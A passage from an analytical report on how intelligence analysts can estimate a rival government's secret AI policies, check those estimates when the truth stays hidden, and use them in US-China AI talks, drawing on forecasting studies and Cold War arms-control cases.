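Reactions can also distort the indicators. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Chinese companies with ordinary commercial aims now have more reason to buy through intermediaries. Unexplained purchases therefore become more common even without a secret state project, so their ratio should fall below 3. Bessent also said Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as China tried to build its own.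 An analyst who tracked only American exports could mistake that substitution for a loss of interest in AI.

As a precaution, analysts can give officials two dated probabilities: one that the project exists today, and another that it will exist in a year if the government acts on the estimate in a specified way. The second is harder to estimate and officials may not welcome it, but an official deciding whether to announce a crash programme needs to know how likely the announcement is to prompt the rival to start the suspected project.

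## Checking accuracy when the truth may stay secret

An official who receives an estimate of 16% will want to know how accurate the analyst's earlier estimates were. Good record-keeping is enough to check most forecasts, but estimates of a rival's undisclosed policies are much harder to check because the answers may come out decades later, selectively, or never.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

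A single outcome can rarely show that a probability estimate was wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, give the example of drawing from a shuffled deck. The top card is sometimes an ace, but that doesn't mean it was a mistake to call an ace unlikely. Skill can only be judged over many estimates.

Analysts are well calibrated if about 70% of the statements to which they assign a 70% probability turn out to be true. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. A forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones at all.

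The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability estimates. It is the average squared difference between each estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An estimate of 70% scores 0.09 if the statement is true and 0.49 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Analysts get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

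In this invented example, three analysts judge the same ten statements, four of which are true.

| Analyst | Estimates | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% for everything | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 70% for the four true statements, 30% for the six false ones | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 100% for five statements (three true), 0% for the other five (one true) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

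The columns are related by a simple formula:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the share of true statements times the share of false ones, here 0.4 × 0.6. The other two terms are calculated by grouping the statements by the probability the analyst gave them. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of true statements and the overall share. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and its share of true statements.

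Analyst B separates true statements from false ones perfectly but is underconfident. C knows more than A, who can't tell them apart, but scores worse because of overconfidence. If C had said 60% and 20% instead of 100% and 0%, C's score would have been 0.20, better than A's.

Brier scores are comparable only between similar sets of questions. The best possible forecaster scores 0.25 on coin tosses but about 0.07 on whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace.

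### The Canadian forecasts

The strongest evidence that intelligence analysts can forecast well is a study of Canadian government analysts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts recorded numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and two outside experts later judged what had happened.

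The analysts gave the actual outcome a better than even chance 94% of the time, and their Brier score was 0.074. The uncertainty term was 0.24, as in the table, so always guessing the more common outcome would have been right only about 60% of the time. Some of the forecasts were probably easy, such as one that gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

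The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. An agency can correct a stable bias of this kind with a formula:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

In the formula, f is the analyst's probability, t is the corrected one and a sets the strength of the correction. The formula pushes probabilities away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards 50% if a is below 1. The best value of a for the Canadian forecasts was 2.2. An estimate of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power of 2.2 is about 11.2, so the corrected probability is 11.2/12.2, or about 0.92. The correction reduced the typical gap between probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes chose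 2.2 to fit these forecasts, so the correction would probably help less with new ones. They warn other agencies against making their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own records.

About 20% of the forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, usually because they were worded too imprecisely. The main results exclude these forecasts, but including them with partial outcomes worsens the Brier score only to 0.090.

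Vague wording was a bigger problem in a later set of 3,622 Canadian forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated words such as "likely" into numbers, but could score only 2,013 of the forecasts and had to leave out the other 1,609 (44%). The scored forecasts were again accurate and underconfident, and their accuracy did not seem to come mainly from easy topics. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and found that much of the accuracy is lost if readers interpret words like "likely" for themselves.

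### A prediction market against written reports

American results look worse. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, where participants used points to trade shares in possible events. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probability each report implied for 99 questions. The reports' probabilities were off by 0.416 on average and the market's by 0.302. Neither was well calibrated. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to put at around 70%, only eight happened. Of the 15 that the market put at around 70%, four happened.

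Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers had given their own forecasts just before they interpreted the reports, so their own views probably influenced their interpretations. He found a correlation of 0.52 between their forecasts and their interpretations. He also calculated that the five readers, working alone, had done about as well as the market with their own first forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.194 compared with the market's 0.188. The probabilities they had read into the reports scored worse, at 0.252.

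Mandel concludes that the study can't show whether the market beats the reports. This seems right, since a score of 0.252 could reflect bad forecasts or the difficulty of extracting numbers from prose. But that difficulty is also a flaw in the reports, because a policymaker reading them would presumably have had the same trouble. At least two readers interpreted the report for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more.

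### Why the results may not carry over to hidden policies

The Canadian forecasts mostly concerned events that became visible within about a year, so experts could usually tell who had been right, and the analysts could notice some of their own mistakes. However, an analyst who estimates whether Beijing has secretly ordered an AGI programme could work for a whole career without clearly learning whether any of those estimates was right.

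Feedback seems to matter a lot for calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants in a three-year tournament who learned the results were only about 3% overconfident, and that training and teamwork reduced this to 1%. The paper contrasts them with political experts in earlier research, who lacked timely and unambiguous feedback and stayed overconfident.

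National security officials do far worse when they answer quickly and without much feedback. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the estimates were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials rated 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

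The officials gave quick answers to a survey, while managers and colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts, so the two results don't contradict each other. But an agency that estimates hidden AI policies can't easily tell which group its own analysts resemble, and a wrong guess can make its estimates much less accurate. For example, the Canadian correction would turn the officials' 90% into 99%.

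Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest comparison to hidden AI policies. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked 199 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether foreign countries intended to get the bomb. Nearly 80% were correct. The tables in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* imply that the share rose from 49% in 1957–58 to 87% in 1960–66. In the first period, only six of the 14 claims that analysts treated as certain were true. Early spy satellites don't seem to explain the improvement, because they mostly photographed other countries' programmes. Miller concludes that American agencies learned from their early failures.

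This is encouraging, since intentions are about as hard to observe as anything in AI policy. However, Miller had to rely on scholars' later lists of countries that had sought nuclear weapons, and using a different list lowers the overall share to 75%. If a country's secret programme has never come to light, a wrong American judgement that it had none would count as correct.

### How secrecy distorts a track record

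Suppose an analyst makes 100 separate judgements that a rival is running some secret AI project, each at 70%, and 60 of them are true. The analyst is overconfident. But outsiders learn the truth about only some of the projects. Half of the real ones eventually come to light, because someone leaks or the government announces them. Only a tenth of the false suspicions are ever cleared up, since a government has trouble proving that it has no project. The visible record is:

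- 30 true judgements (half of 60)
- 4 false judgements (a tenth of 40)

In the 34 cases where the truth came out, the analyst appears to have been right 30 times, or 88% of the time, and so looks underconfident. The Brier score on those cases is 0.14. On all 100 cases it is 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

An agency that trusted the visible record would set a at about 2.4 in the correction formula, close to the Canadian value, to turn 70% into 88%. This would make the analyst's forecasts less accurate, raising their true Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.32.

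The bias reverses for judgements that a rival has no project. Suppose an analyst makes 100 of these with 70% confidence, and 80 are true. If the same disclosure rates apply, outsiders confirm eight of the 80 true judgements and discover ten of the 20 hidden projects. Only 44% of the 18 judgements that can be checked are right, so the analyst looks badly overconfident despite being underconfident.

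If the agency knew the disclosure rates, it could correct for them. In the first example, it would divide the 30 judgements found true by a half, giving 60 true judgements in total, and the 4 found false by a tenth, giving 40 false ones. But the agency can't measure those rates without knowing about the cases that are still secret, so it can only set limits on the analyst's accuracy. If all 66 unresolved judgements in the first example were false, the analyst would have been right 30% of the time, and if all were true, 96%. An honest report of this record would give that range alongside the 88%.

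### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) describes how Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union had a growing lead in ICBMs, and how this supposed "missile gap" influenced the arms race long afterwards.

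According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, secret American intelligence forecasts first expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest. In August 1958, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. It was easy to mistake this judgement about capability for a forecast of what Moscow would decide to build.

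The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* show that the American agencies disagreed widely by 1960. The table compares the forecasts with later figures, including one from the military history site Weapons and Warfare and one from an intelligence estimate that the US State Department published.

| Date | Forecast number of Soviet ICBMs | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | Air Force intelligence chief: 50 | 4 in place |
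| Mid-1961 | Army and Navy: 50; CIA: 150; Air Force: 200 | CIA's revised view in spring 1961: probably 50–100 |
| Mid-1963 | Army and Navy: 200; CIA: 400; Air Force: 700 | 205–235 launchers in mid-1964, a year later |

Only the first row compares a forecast with something close to a count. In the other rows, the later figure is also an American estimate, though the one for 1964 rested on much better evidence.

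In its 1968 *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, the CIA admitted that the national estimates of 1957–60 had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet missile force and that nobody had found the error until 1961. The agency had explained in June 1961 that missiles were hard to estimate because it had to rely much more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking than it did for bombers, where it had mainly used good information on production and deployment (CIA, 1961). Agents, intercepted communications and photographs supplied the missing information in late 1961 (CIA, 1975). Estimates of AI policy may never be corrected so clearly.

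The missile gap, the German bomb and Iraq's weapons are famous because intelligence got them wrong, so they are a biased sample. Correct forecasts rarely lead to congressional hearings. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that Congress holds hearings when intelligence fails, for example after the Arab uprisings of 2011, which few people had foreseen.

Miller's data provide a fairer sample from the same period. In 1957 and 1958, when the missile forecasts were rising, about half the agencies' judgements of nuclear intentions were also wrong, and most of the errors were exaggerations. The famous miss was fairly typical of its time. But anyone who used it to predict the agencies' accuracy in the 1960s would have been far too pessimistic, at least about nuclear intentions.

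### Partial remedies

An agency can score predictions about the parts of a hidden policy that later become visible. Stastny and Lehner similarly turned vague reports into questions that could be scored. In their fictional example, a warning of "widespread internal violence" becomes a question about whether two groups will fight and cause at least 100 deaths within a week. Analysts of AI policy could build a record by predicting draft laws, budgets and chip purchases. As with language models in forecasting tournaments, a good record would be weaker evidence of skill at detecting secret orders than of skill at predicting visible events. This is partly because officials who hide a programme also try to hide any effects that outsiders could score.

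Old predictions can be tested more directly once archives open. Alexander George used captured German records to check wartime inferences from propaganda. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, by researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, covers ten openly available products, including the main judgements of two declassified national estimates, and finds them reasonably calibrated. However, governments choose what to declassify, and they usually do so after the analysts have retired. Testing current analysts or language models on old cases is also difficult, because the analysts may remember the outcome and the models' training data may include it.

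Consistency is the only one of these checks that works even if the rival never reveals the truth. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% in 244 pairs. The officials were evidently too ready to believe whichever statement they were shown.

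An agency could run the same test on its China analysts in an afternoon. It might ask half of them how likely it is that Beijing has ordered a priority AGI programme, and the other half how likely it is that Beijing hasn't. If the averages are 40% and 70%, they add up to 110% instead of 100%, and dividing both by 1.1 gives about 36% and 64%. The adjusted estimates are consistent but may still be wrong, since averages of 90% and 10% would pass the test whether or not the programme exists.

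Comparing forecasts from independent teams can show how thin the evidence is. In 1960, forecasts of Soviet missiles for the following year ranged from 50 to 200, so officials should not have trusted any single number. Choosing the best team afterwards is harder. The Army and Navy came closest, but they competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force may have suited them. The Air Force still disagreed with its colleagues in September 1961, according to the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), but it had cut its forecast for mid-1963 from 700 launchers to about 250, much closer to the 205–235 that American intelligence estimated for a year later. It would have been a mistake to discount this new forecast because the Air Force had one of the worst records in 1960.

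Training on questions with known answers may also help. Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials, almost entirely because they became more cautious. A score of 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% every time, and Friedman tested the officials only once, so the improvement may not last.

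### Numbers in place of words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favourable odds. He approved the invasion at the Bay of Pigs, which failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the episode to introduce a test of how much information such phrases lose.

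Researchers rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament into the few categories that official language allows. The standard list of terms, from "remote" to "almost certainly", has seven categories. Statements of low, moderate or high confidence have three, and phrases such as "we assess" and "we judge" effectively have two. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Judges could check the outcomes of all these forecasts, but the evidence about hidden policies is usually poorer, so the extra precision may be less useful there.

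Avoiding numbers doesn't make analysts more modest, though critics worry that numbers make a guess look scientific. When the officials in Friedman's survey used words, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Numbers also make it easier to warn policymakers early, because an analyst can put a danger at 15% without claiming to expect it. If the danger never arrives, that estimate's Brier score is only about 0.02. This helps answer an objection MITRE heard from analysts, that those who wait until they are confident will warn policymakers too late.

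Agencies that dislike publishing numbers can record them privately, as the Canadian analysts did. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest a default value for each probability word. On the official American scale, "likely" would mean about 65%, close to the 69% average that people gave it across 20 studies. With a dated internal log, an agency could also count the estimates nobody has been able to check. In the selection example that count is 66 out of 100, and an official needs to know it before trusting the analyst's 88%.

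## Using estimates in arms control and AI talks

A government preparing for talks can use an estimate of a rival's AI policy in four ways, some of which may require a much higher probability than others.

| Use | What it requires | Who pays most for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Setting one's own negotiating position | The best available probability, however low | One's own side |
| Choosing what to ask for | Enough doubt that the answer could change a decision | Both sides, usually only a little |
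| Accusing the other side | Strong evidence that a specific act broke a specific promise | The accused if innocent, and the accuser's credibility |
| Persuading allies or a legislature | Evidence that sceptics can check | People who had no part in making the estimate |

The required probability depends on two losses. Let F be the loss from acting on an estimate that turns out to be false, and M the loss from ignoring one that is true. Acting is worthwhile if the probability is above:

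F / (F + M)

Suppose a diplomat is deciding whether to ask a rival privately about a suspected data centre. With invented losses of 1 for a needless question and 9 for a missed data centre, the question is worth asking if the probability that the data centre exists is above 10%. For a public accusation, the losses might be reversed. If a false accusation means a loss of 9 in trust, and waiting a year for better evidence means a loss of 1 even if the suspicion is correct, the threshold rises to 90%. Even that is not very safe for a government that accuses often, since ten independent accusations, each with a 90% chance of being right, have only a 35% chance of all being right.

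The formula gives a sensible answer only if whoever applies it counts everybody's losses. Officials seem least likely to do this when their government is trying to persuade allies or a legislature. Congress voted on Iraq days after receiving the 2002 estimate, and the people harmed by the mistake were mostly soldiers and Iraqi civilians. An official who leaves their losses out of F will conclude that quite weak evidence is enough.

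### American numbers for Soviet missiles

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. The Soviet delegation would not give figures for its own forces, so both sides used American estimates of them. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, reportedly asked an American to stop discussing Soviet weapons in front of Soviet diplomats, who were not supposed to know about them.

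The first agreement, signed in May 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers but did not list how many each side had. Washington put the Soviet total at 1,618, including launchers under construction. The submarine count was harder to agree on. Moscow said it had 48 modern missile submarines built or under construction, several more than American intelligence had counted. It had a reason to exaggerate, because a higher baseline meant a larger allowance. The two sides settled on a Soviet baseline of 740 submarine launchers.

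By the second agreement, SALT II, in June 1979, Moscow had agreed to state its own numbers. It listed 2,504 missile launchers and heavy bombers. The chief Soviet negotiator reportedly said that handing over such figures had repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The US Senate never approved the treaty.

American estimates worked as shared data partly because missile silos and submarines are large enough for satellites to count. It also helped that neither side was accusing the other, so Soviet officers could object to a number that hurt them without admitting anything. But their silence didn't confirm a number, since they would have gladly left an American undercount of Soviet weapons uncorrected.

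Washington could do something similar for AI by presenting its estimates of the chips in China's largest data centres and inviting corrections, and Beijing could do the same for American sites. In talks on a freeze, each side would have a reason to overstate its chip count, as Moscow did with submarines. Estimates of how fast a laboratory's methods are improving would be much less suitable. METR had to work inside Anthropic to make such an estimate for that one company, and the result was still very uncertain.

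### A radar in the wrong place

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualifier. Soviet officials let three members of Congress look around the unfinished site in September 1987. Two years later Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

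The American case was strong because the treaty's rule concerned a radar's location and direction, and a satellite can photograph both. Only its purpose was in dispute, and the radar closely resembled one that Moscow acknowledged was for early warning. The radar also couldn't be moved, so anyone who doubted the American account in 1984 could still check it in 1987.

Some American officials went further and argued that the radar was part of a plan for a nationwide missile defence. This claim about Soviet intentions was probably wrong, although Washington was right about the breach. Later Soviet accounts suggest that planners chose the site mainly because a legal one farther north would have cost much more.

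### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a "yellow rain" that fell from aircraft and made people ill. The US government said the Soviet Union and its allies were using trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce, and in March 1982 it attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan to chemical and toxin attacks. Using toxins would have broken the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and making them as weapons would have broken the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

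The first physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which a university laboratory had found the toxins. But scientists found that the yellow spots on other samples were full of pollen. In 1983 Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, and his colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. The following year they went to Thailand and saw bees produce a shower of these droppings. British and US Army laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the toxins.

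Bees had produced the spots, but that didn't explain every illness or death that refugees reported. Because bees would leave such spots with or without an attack, the spots had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the accusation now depended on the refugees' accounts and a few laboratory results that others couldn't repeat. When American investigators interviewed the refugees again, they found that many of the accounts were second-hand or inconsistent. The US government never withdrew the charge, and a few specialists still defend it, but most outside scientists who examined the evidence came to doubt it.

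The Soviet Union was in fact running a vast secret biological weapons programme at the time. An analyst could have been 90% confident that Moscow was breaking the convention, and been right, while having weak evidence about what had fallen on Laos. Harmless explanations need testing too. Moscow blamed bad meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and Meselson at first found this plausible. He later led the team that traced the outbreak to a leak from a military laboratory.

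Evidence about AI could easily resemble the disputed leaf sample and refugee accounts behind the US "yellow rain" accusations more than the Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites could photograph. If Washington suspected that a Chinese command system was choosing targets without a human, the proof would be in software that satellites can't see, and a witness or a leaked file would be open to the same doubts as the yellow rain evidence.

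### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. They produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, according to China-US Focus. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government published its own account of the meeting. Some summaries make the agreement sound broader. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes an agreement to avoid giving AI control of "nuclear weapons systems". In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes of keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control". An official who had read only the summaries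 might accuse the other side of breaching the agreement by using AI in a missile-warning system, although the agreed wording arguably doesn't cover that use.

The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, as the newsletter AI Safety in China notes. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements.

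China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first session of the new AI dialogue with the US had taken place during the latest round of economic and trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi was in Washington that week, where he called for keeping AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

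*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts of the September agreement, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". The American text set the next exchange for "by November 2026" and the Chinese text for "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have fit only the American text. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing said only that it "respects" the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

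The records of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ much more. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, he described an agreement that humans would always be involved in military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition.

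The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries *should* coordinate against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The only agreement it mentions is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

This silence is evidence because Chinese state media did report the September agreement. A day after the visit ended, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed both the dialogue and the incident channel as points of consensus. Suppose an analyst who has heard Bessent is 60% confident that Beijing considers itself committed to human involvement in military decisions. The analyst thinks the Chinese account would omit such a commitment 40% of the time if it existed, perhaps because the military objected to publicity,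 and would not mention one 95% of the time if it didn't. The omission then lowers the odds from 1.5 to about 0.63, a probability of 39%. These inputs are guesses, and Xinhua published its account on the evening of the meeting, so China could still confirm the commitment later, which would change the estimate.

An estimate of 39% gives an American negotiator good reason to ask for an agreed text when the leaders meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But if the United States later found a Chinese weapon acting on its own, it would struggle to call that a breach, because it would first have to show that China had promised anything.

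A Chinese negotiator has to judge whether American promises will last. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails, and in November he reportedly agreed to some. The United States tightened chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting did not resolve the dispute over them (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding (AsiaOne). Whether or not he is sincere, even a modest chance that the next president will disown a spoken agreement is a good reason for Beijing to ask for a written one.

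### The unofficial talks

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. Diplomats call such talks Track 2 because the participants don't negotiate for their governments. Xiao and colleagues write that after 14 rounds, the dialogue has produced project reports from each side and three reports on AI terminology.

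Shared definitions make estimates more useful in negotiations. An estimate of whether a rival will keep humans in control is of little use if the two delegations understand "human control" differently. Neither government has said exactly what it means by that phrase, and specialists disagree about how to translate the Chinese term for AGI.

Sun suggests that experts should next divide nuclear weapons systems and conflict scenarios into steps and identify the risks of AI at each one. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic, so he wants the two sides to seek red lines both can accept. Dividing the problem into steps would make estimates easier to use, because asking whether Beijing will let AI filter missile warnings is better than asking whether it will keep humans in control.

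It is hard to tell how much the dialogue has influenced either government. Its participants discussed military AI for years before the 2024 nuclear agreement, but the agreement might have happened without them, and most accounts of the dialogue's value come from people who take part in it. Other unofficial groups have also produced agreed texts. In one, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026), participants agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can handle alone. This statement is not binding, but it may show officials which wording the other side can accept.

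### No model on the table

There is no public record of anyone bringing a predictive model to US-China AI talks, official or unofficial. The published agendas cover model testing, human judgement and incident alerts, and nothing in them suggests that either side has shown the other a forecast of its behaviour. But the records of the closed sessions are secret, and either government may well use models privately to prepare, as the CIA does with its simulated leaders.

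Negotiators in other fields have accepted a shared model. During the UN talks on the law of the sea in the late 1970s, delegations argued over how much seabed mining companies should pay, and many came to rely on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer model that estimated a mine's profits. Both sides had an interest in getting its predictions of costs and revenues right. They would presumably have been less willing to accept a model that predicted one of the delegations would cheat. If AI negotiators ever use a shared model, it will more likely forecast something like the growth in computing power than a rival government's intentions.

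### A prediction is not a breach

A 90% chance that a government will break a promise next year doesn't mean it has broken one. Treating a forecast as a violation would punish a state for something it could still decide against, which seems to me a decisive reason not to use a forecast as an accusation.

It has much less force against the other uses, since a government that expects a promise to fail can ask for a stronger one.

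Negotiators can also write the agreement so that an early, visible step counts as the breach. The ABM Treaty was meant to prevent a nationwide missile defence, which a country might assemble quickly once it had the radars. Large radars take years to build, so the treaty restricted where they could go, and Washington could object to the Krasnoyarsk radar without having to prove what Moscow planned to do with it. An AI agreement might similarly require each side to give notice before gathering more than 100,000 chips at one site. Failing to give notice would be a breach whatever the chips were for.

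### Estimates made to order

Governments can shape an estimate to suit a policy they already want. The yellow rain charge came while the Reagan administration was seeking money for new chemical weapons, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was useful to supporters of an American missile defence. But a convenient estimate can still be correct, as the radar was a violation.

The pressure can also make an estimate more reassuring. An administration that has just announced an agreement doesn't want to hear that the other side is ignoring it. Bessent presented the military AI understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, which gives his department an incentive to believe that Beijing agreed to it. Chinese officials who have told Xi that the dialogue is working have a similar incentive.

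Analysts can protect an estimate somewhat by recording it, with its date and any dissents, before officials choose a policy. Recording what evidence would lower the estimate also helps. In the yellow rain case, requiring a second laboratory to confirm the toxins before anyone made a speech would probably have delayed or stopped the accusation. A determined president could still ignore the analysts, but a legislature could later ask to see the record.

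### Accusations and the end of talks

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that Washington will find it harder to hold technical safety talks if it publicly attributes China's AI advances to theft and loopholes (Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*). This is plausible because Chinese officials who cooperate with an accuser risk looking weak at home.

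But talks have survived some harsh accusations. Washington and Moscow signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, during the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) recounts. The summit went ahead, and the leaders agreed to start the AI dialogue. Two cases can't show that accusations are harmless, and the dialogue might have achieved more without the memo.

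The risk also depends on the kind of talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated deal and no bargaining over export controls. Neither government could accuse the other of breaking a promise, because neither would have made one, so estimates would mainly help each side decide what to ask. Domino Theory reports that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby wants Washington to consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact. That would require much better estimates, because the United States would be giving up something valuable for a promise it would then have to check.

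Governments can often ask a rival about its conduct privately rather than accuse it or stay silent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance confidentially. In 1975 the Americans asked there about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles during tests, which the ABM Treaty restricted. The Soviets denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped. The United States did not have to prove its case, and its evidence might not have held up in public. The AI channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September is for reporting incidents, so the two governments would have to widen its purpose or set up another body to ask such questions.

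## Deciding what to disclose

A government that wants others to believe its estimate of a rival has to decide how much of the evidence to show them. More evidence usually persuades more people, but the government can lose a source by releasing evidence that came from it.

### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to reveal intelligence about another state's violations but hold back for fear of exposing how they got it. If an accuser quotes a private meeting, the rival can work out that an attendee talked or that someone was eavesdropping. It can then close the leak, and the accuser loses any future intelligence from that source.

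Their solution is an international body that can keep secrets. A government gives its evidence to the body, which analyses and acts on it without circulating the original. In February 1993, for example, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, viewed American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea at a closed meeting. The board then demanded access to the sites. Washington had persuaded the board without publishing the photographs, although North Korea still refused to let the inspectors in.

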